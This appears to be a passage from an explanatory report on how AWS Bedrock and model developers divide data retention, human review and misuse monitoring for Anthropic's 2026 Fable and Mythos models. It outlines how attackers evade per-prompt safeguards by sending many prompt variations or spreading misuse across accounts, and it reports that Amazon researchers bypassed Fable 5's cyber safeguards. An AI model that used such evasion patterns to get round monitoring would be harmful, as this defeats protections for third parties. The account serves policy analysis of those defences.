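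The two companies' approaches to storing traffic have therefore become more similar. Microsoft no longer says that it stores everything, while AWS, which once said it stored nothing, now keeps flagged traffic for most OpenAI models. Microsoft also says that OpenAI can't see Azure customers' prompts. So whenever one company runs another's model, the company that trained the model may not be the one that can watch its use, even if the company running it doesn't offer many models.

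### Philomin on regulation

Contracts between the provider, AWS and the bank do little to protect the hospital, but a law could. Philomin wanted regulation to be consistent across countries, but he did not tell TechRadar which duties should fall on the provider, the cloud company or the customer.

Common rules would suit AWS, which sells the same service in many countries. They would also help its customers, because AWS's policy makes customers responsible for complying with the laws that apply to their use of the service, including the EU's AI Act. Without common rules, a bank operating in ten countries would have to work through ten sets of requirements. Some of these requirements differ for good reasons, since countries already regulate financial advice differently. The case for common rules is stronger for cyberattacks, because the attacker and the targets may all be in different countries.

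## How the division changed with Claude Fable 5 in 2026

Anthropic's most capable models arrived on Bedrock with new conditions in June 2026, a year after Philomin left AWS. The events that followed are a test of the arrangement he helped build, though not of anything he said about it.

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of one model. Claude Mythos 5 went only to a small group of vetted organizations, because it is unusually good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. Claude Fable 5, the version for general use, has extra safeguards. Classifiers, which are smaller AI systems, check for dangerous requests in areas such as cybersecurity and biology. If they find one, the older model Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead.

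To use either version on Bedrock, a customer had to let AWS share its prompts and outputs with Anthropic, because Anthropic required 30 days' retention and human review. AWS warned near the end of its launch post that the data would leave the AWS boundary. But in a shorter notice the same day, AWS (2026) told customers that Bedrock keeps their data within AWS infrastructure. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* also says that retained Bedrock data stays on AWS. Both accounts could be true if AWS stored the data and Anthropic read it there, but neither company explained this clearly. An insurer that chose Bedrock to keep medical details from Anthropic would care more about who could read them than where they were stored.

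### Why Anthropic wanted the data

Anthropic's reason was that some misuse shows only across many exchanges. One of its examples is an attacker who sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt in the hope that one will work. Suppose each variation has a 1% chance of getting past the safeguards, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of 300 succeeds is:

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

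A system that judges each prompt separately and then discards it can't tell that the successful one was the 300th attempt. A month of records makes the pattern obvious. Espionage and extortion campaigns can be harder to spot because each request may look like ordinary office or programming work. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* adds that some attackers had used credentials stolen from the company's business customers, and that the most sophisticated misuse can be spread over several accounts.

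Anthropic said it does not train models on business customers' data without permission. By default, none of its staff could read the retained conversations. A small group of approved reviewers could read them in limited cases, such as when its software flagged something, and a tamper-proof log recorded each time they did.

The argument for keeping records is good, and it applies to the attack on the hospital, where neither the bank nor the provider could see enough to act. But it shows only that someone has to keep the records and look through them, not that Anthropic has to do it.

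### The dispute over Bedrock's neutrality

Chris Farris, a cloud security researcher, objected the next day in an article for Securosis (2026). He argued that Bedrock's entire value had been its neutral position between companies and model providers. Without that neutrality, he wrote, Bedrock was "first-party Anthropic, with fewer features".

The change also created legal work for regulated companies. They have to know which firms process their customers' data, so using Fable 5 meant adding Anthropic to the list, amending contracts and checking that the sharing was lawful. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* quoted a German user who called the condition a "deal breaker". Another user, who worked with health data under a contract with AWS, did not know whether Anthropic would sign one too.

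Farris was angriest about the lack of warning. AWS introduced the setting at the same time as the models, and a single API request could change it for a whole account. An engineer with the right key could agree to share a company's data before its security team had heard of the setting. AWS had built a control that let a company forbid this for all its accounts, but according to Securosis, AWS had not yet published the instructions when it announced the models. One way of changing the setting also wrote to a different log from the rest of Bedrock, so a company's existing alerts could miss the change.

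AWS responded in its documentation that nothing had changed for models released before Fable 5 and that customers remained in full control. Customers had to explicitly choose data sharing before Bedrock would run the new models. AWS later advised them to use Fable 5 in a Bedrock project separate from their other applications.

This answer works for an insurer whose assistant already ran on an older Claude model, because its prompts still went to the same places. It doesn't address the complaint about advance warning, since AWS could have published the controls before releasing the models. Farris went too far in writing that the neutrality was gone, because it still held for every other model on the service. But Anthropic intended to put the same condition on future models of similar ability, so the exception would have grown as customers upgraded.

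### Withdrawal and return

The models were available for three days before Anthropic suspended them. On 12 June the US government placed export controls on them, which barred Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access, even inside the United States. Anthropic explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had no reliable way to check nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. AWS wrote in a note added to its launch post that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access because of the order.

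The order came after Amazon's own researchers found a way around some of Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. Amazon told Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Jassy then mentioned the problem to White House officials during a call about something else, and they encouraged him to tell the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent that he was worried about the cyber capabilities of all the leading models, including those from other developers. The Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic the following evening, and the models were offline within about five hours.

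Amazon was Anthropic's host, its competitor and one of its largest investors, with at least $13 billion in the company. It isn't clear whether Jassy expected the government to act as it did. An Amazon spokesperson told Herrera and Nolan that governments often ask Amazon for advice on security risks and that it keeps those discussions private.

US officials maintained that the weakness gave users access to dangerous capabilities. Anthropic tested several less capable models, found they could do the same things, and described the work involved as routine and defensive. It still trained a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also flags more harmless programming requests, the same trade-off customers face when they set Guardrails.

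The government lifted the controls on 30 June. Anthropic restored its own service on 1 July and promised to restore access on cloud platforms as quickly as possible. The Japanese company Classmethod got a reply from Fable 5 on Bedrock that same day (*Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock*, 2026). The model had been unavailable for 19 days, and customers still had to accept data retention to use it.

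Amy Herzog, AWS's chief information security officer, announced the return in *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers*. She wrote that when AWS releases models, it considers its responsibilities to customers and "to the Internet and society as a whole". She argued that attackers should not get powerful new abilities before companies, governments and universities have had a chance to protect themselves. AWS's red team, which attacks systems to find their flaws, had helped Anthropic improve the safeguards.

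Herzog's statement covers outsiders such as the patients of the attacked hospital, but it gives them no enforceable right. Even so, Amazon did something for outsiders when it tested another company's model after release and reported what it found. No customer could have requested this through a setting.

### AWS takes over the review

Fable 5.1 came to Bedrock on 1 September with different terms. AWS would keep prompts and outputs within its boundary, Amazon's staff would carry out any human review, and Anthropic would not receive the data. The next day, ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026) noted that AWS's service terms no longer included a sentence about transferring customers' content to Anthropic, but still required customers to opt in.

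AWS now also applies the newer terms to the original Fable 5 and to Fable 5.2, which came out in November. By AWS's account, its general promise that model providers don't receive customers' data is therefore accurate again.

| Data retention mode | Who stores the data | Who may read it | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| "none" | Nobody | Nobody | Not kept |
| "default" | AWS, if the model's policy requires it | AWS, to detect abuse | Depends on the model |
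| "aws_review" (since Fable 5.1) | AWS, for models that require review | AWS's software and staff | Up to 30 days |
| "provider_data_share" in June 2026 | Accounts differed on whether the data left AWS | Anthropic, for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Up to 30 days |
| "provider_data_share" now | AWS, as under "aws_review" | AWS, as under "aws_review" | Up to 30 days |

A fifth option, "inherit", tells a project to use the account's setting, or the model's own default if the account has none.

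The mode sets the most that the customer permits, and each model uses only as much of that permission as it needs. If the insurer chooses "aws_review" so that it can use Fable 5.2, AWS may keep its Fable prompts but still keeps nothing from Opus 4.8. If the insurer chooses "none", it can use Opus 4.8 but not Fable 5.2.

AWS's pages differ on how much its staff may read. Its abuse-detection terms limit human review of Fable 5 and 5.1 to traffic that its classifiers have flagged, but its data retention documentation allows AWS to review any request to a model that requires human review. A cautious customer should plan for the broader access.

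For most OpenAI models on Bedrock, AWS keeps only flagged traffic. Eligible customers can also ask AWS to keep nothing. If the insurer sent 1,000,000 requests a month and the classifiers flagged one in 1,000, AWS would keep about 1,000 requests with GPT-6 Astra and all 1,000,000 with Fable 5.2.

### Covered Models

Anthropic classifies Fable 5.1 as a Covered Model, meaning a model so much more capable than earlier ones that its misuse poses more risk. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists six: Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2, and Mythos 5, 5.1 and 5.2. Extra rules on retention, review and access apply to these models wherever customers get them, including on Google's and Microsoft's clouds.

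A customer therefore can't avoid the rules by switching cloud providers. The insurer still has a privacy reason to use Bedrock rather than buy from Anthropic directly, but that reason is weaker than before because AWS staff may now read some of the insurer's prompts.

### Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Banks, hospitals and law firms often restrict who may see confidential files, and an AWS reviewer can be as much of a problem for them as an Anthropic one. In September Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, designed with more than 100 customers and the three largest cloud companies. A customer can store the retained data in its own cloud account, under its own encryption keys. Automated systems search a rolling window of that data for signs of serious misuse or stolen credentials and send alerts to the customer, whose staff investigate. The program does not require anyone at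 Anthropic to read the data.

Anthropic does not charge for this, but the customer pays its cloud company for the storage. Kovacs (2026) reported in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* that the system entered public beta in late November.

Eligible customers can use the Fable models with no retention through 31 December 2026. The exemption covers only internal use, so a bank might get it for a tool its analysts use but probably not for an assistant for account holders. The usage policy and real-time classifiers still apply, and Anthropic can withdraw the exemption. Without stored data, nobody can search for the slow patterns that retention was meant to reveal. Anthropic has accepted that risk for four months with customers it considers suitable.

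The permanent system should work well against an outsider who steals a bank's credentials, because the bank wants to catch the thief and knows what its normal traffic looks like. It depends much more on trust when the problem is inside the customer. A careless company could ignore its alerts, and a dishonest one would be investigating itself. Restricting the program to eligible customers reduces this danger, but an attacker who splits a job across several companies might still trigger only a minor-looking alert at each one.

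### Choosing a model and its conditions

When Fable 5 disappeared in June, every other model on Bedrock stayed available, including Opus 4.8. Companies that had already tested a replacement could switch that evening, but those that had built everything around Fable 5 had to wait without knowing for how long. This strongly supports having more than one model.

It is weaker support for having more than one developer, because the most obvious replacement was another Claude model. An earlier episode in the same dispute is better evidence, because switching to another Claude model did not help the federal agencies affected. Herrera and Nolan reported that the Trump administration ordered federal agencies to stop using any of Anthropic's models after the company refused to let the Pentagon use them without certain limits.

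The conditions on Fable 5 also limited what customers could choose. A bank can decide how Guardrails should treat an insult, but it could not use Fable 5 without retention. It had to accept Anthropic's terms or use a different model. Even the later exemption requires Anthropic's approval. That is frustrating for an honest bank, but outsiders need some controls of this kind.

Customers did have some influence, because they could switch providers. Willing (2026) reported in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* that Anthropic's change in September followed complaints from businesses. It also came a month after OpenAI announced a way to monitor its leading models without keeping customers' prompts. Customers have gained privacy, with little harm to anyone if these newer methods catch as much misuse as the old ones. If they catch less, competition for customers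 will have weakened a protection for people who had no say in the choice.
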